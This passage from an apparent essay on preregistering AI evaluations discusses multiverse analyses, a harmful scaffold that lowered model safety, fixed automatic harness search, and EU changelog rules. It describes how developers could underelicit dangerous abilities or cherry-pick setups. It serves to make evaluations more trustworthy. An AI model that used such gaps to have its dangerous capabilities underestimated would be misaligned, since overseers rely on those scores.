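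When a choice has no best answer, a tester can try every option and publish all the scores. Two scaffolds, two prompts and two judges make eight set-ups. The tester only has to run the model on the test four times, once for each combination of scaffold and prompt, because both judges can grade the same saved answers.

Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by an irrelevant number, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as proof that the effect is robust.

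Testers therefore have to list their set-ups before they see the results, or choosing what to list becomes one more free choice. The m-value depends on a similar list. Vaccaro asks researchers to name every prompt and model in advance, report all of them, and state how they will combine the results, whether by averaging, plotting the whole range or taking the worst case. For a test of dangerous abilities, the highest score in the list may be the relevant one. Because the tester announced the size of the list, readers can allow for how much of that score may be luck.

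The harmful scaffold lowered safety significantly in all 18 of Gringras's main analyses, so that finding is solid. For a scaffold in which a second agent criticises the first one's answer, the registered analysis found a drop of 0.8 points, but 74.2% of the 384 exploratory analyses, which used five of the models, found a significant improvement. If Gringras had reported only the registered result, he would have followed his plan but still given readers the wrong impression of how firm that result was.

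### Whether anyone can plan elicitation

People who do elicitation object to fixing these choices in advance. Their job is to find out which prompt or tool will bring out an ability, so a plan that fixed the prompt before they started would guarantee a weak test.

But a tester can fix the search procedure in advance without predicting what it will find. Xu and Chen did this with automatic harness search. They fixed the starting prompt, the 300 practice questions, a budget of 6,000 graded attempts, and the rule for choosing a winner, including how to handle ties. They locked the winner before running any of the test questions. On a set of financial news sentences, the harnesses the search found beat the starting set-up by 11.9 to 17.0 points on questions not used in the search, and also beat always giving the most common answer. On a reading-comprehension test, the search produced no meaningful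 gain.

A plan for human experts could be similar. Three engineers would have two weeks and 40 practice tasks to try any scaffold they like, then run the best-performing version once on the held-out tasks. Vaccaro allows researchers to make decisions during a study if they set the rule in advance. In her example, they add 500 tokens of context if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, and switch to harder items if it is above 90%.

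In a comparison, both models should get the same search budget. In a test for dangerous abilities, the plan should also set a minimum amount of search, since a developer that would welcome a low score can easily stay under a maximum. If scores are still rising when the budget runs out, the tester can start a second stage with new held-out tasks. The plan can't ensure that people try hard, because a team could meet a two-week minimum with half-hearted work. This is one reason to have outsiders do some of the elicitation.

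Vaccaro argues that preregistration is useful even when tests are cheap, because expense used to limit how many variations people tried and now something else has to. She is responding to economists she quotes, who couldn't see the benefit "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". Her argument seems right for short question sets. Large agent tests still cost enough to discourage people from casually trying variations, though perhaps not at a company with its own computers.

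A dishonest developer can also try out setups first and register afterwards, or register ten plans privately and show only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues note that the registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and that the Open Science Framework eventually makes every plan public. A developer could still lie about pilot work, but that would be a specific claim that someone could disprove with invoices, run logs or a former employee's account, whereas a launch page that doesn't mention pilot work gives readers no claim to check.

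### What official bodies ask for

Carro and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute already uses preregistration, partly because it speeds up the work. They also cite two sets of recommendations from 2025, one of which calls preregistration the gold standard. But they found few details in any of these about how to preregister a test.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires some developers to declare changes to their reports on models. Developers sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models could pose systemic risks commit to rigorous, up-to-date evaluations and send a report on each model to the AI Office. When they update a report, they must add a changelog with a version number, the date, and how and why they changed it.

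That would cover a developer that revises a published score, as OpenAI did on the day it launched Astra, if the score was in the report. It wouldn't cover what happened before the first version, so a developer that tried nine prompts and two judges before filing its report wouldn't have to mention them in the changelog.
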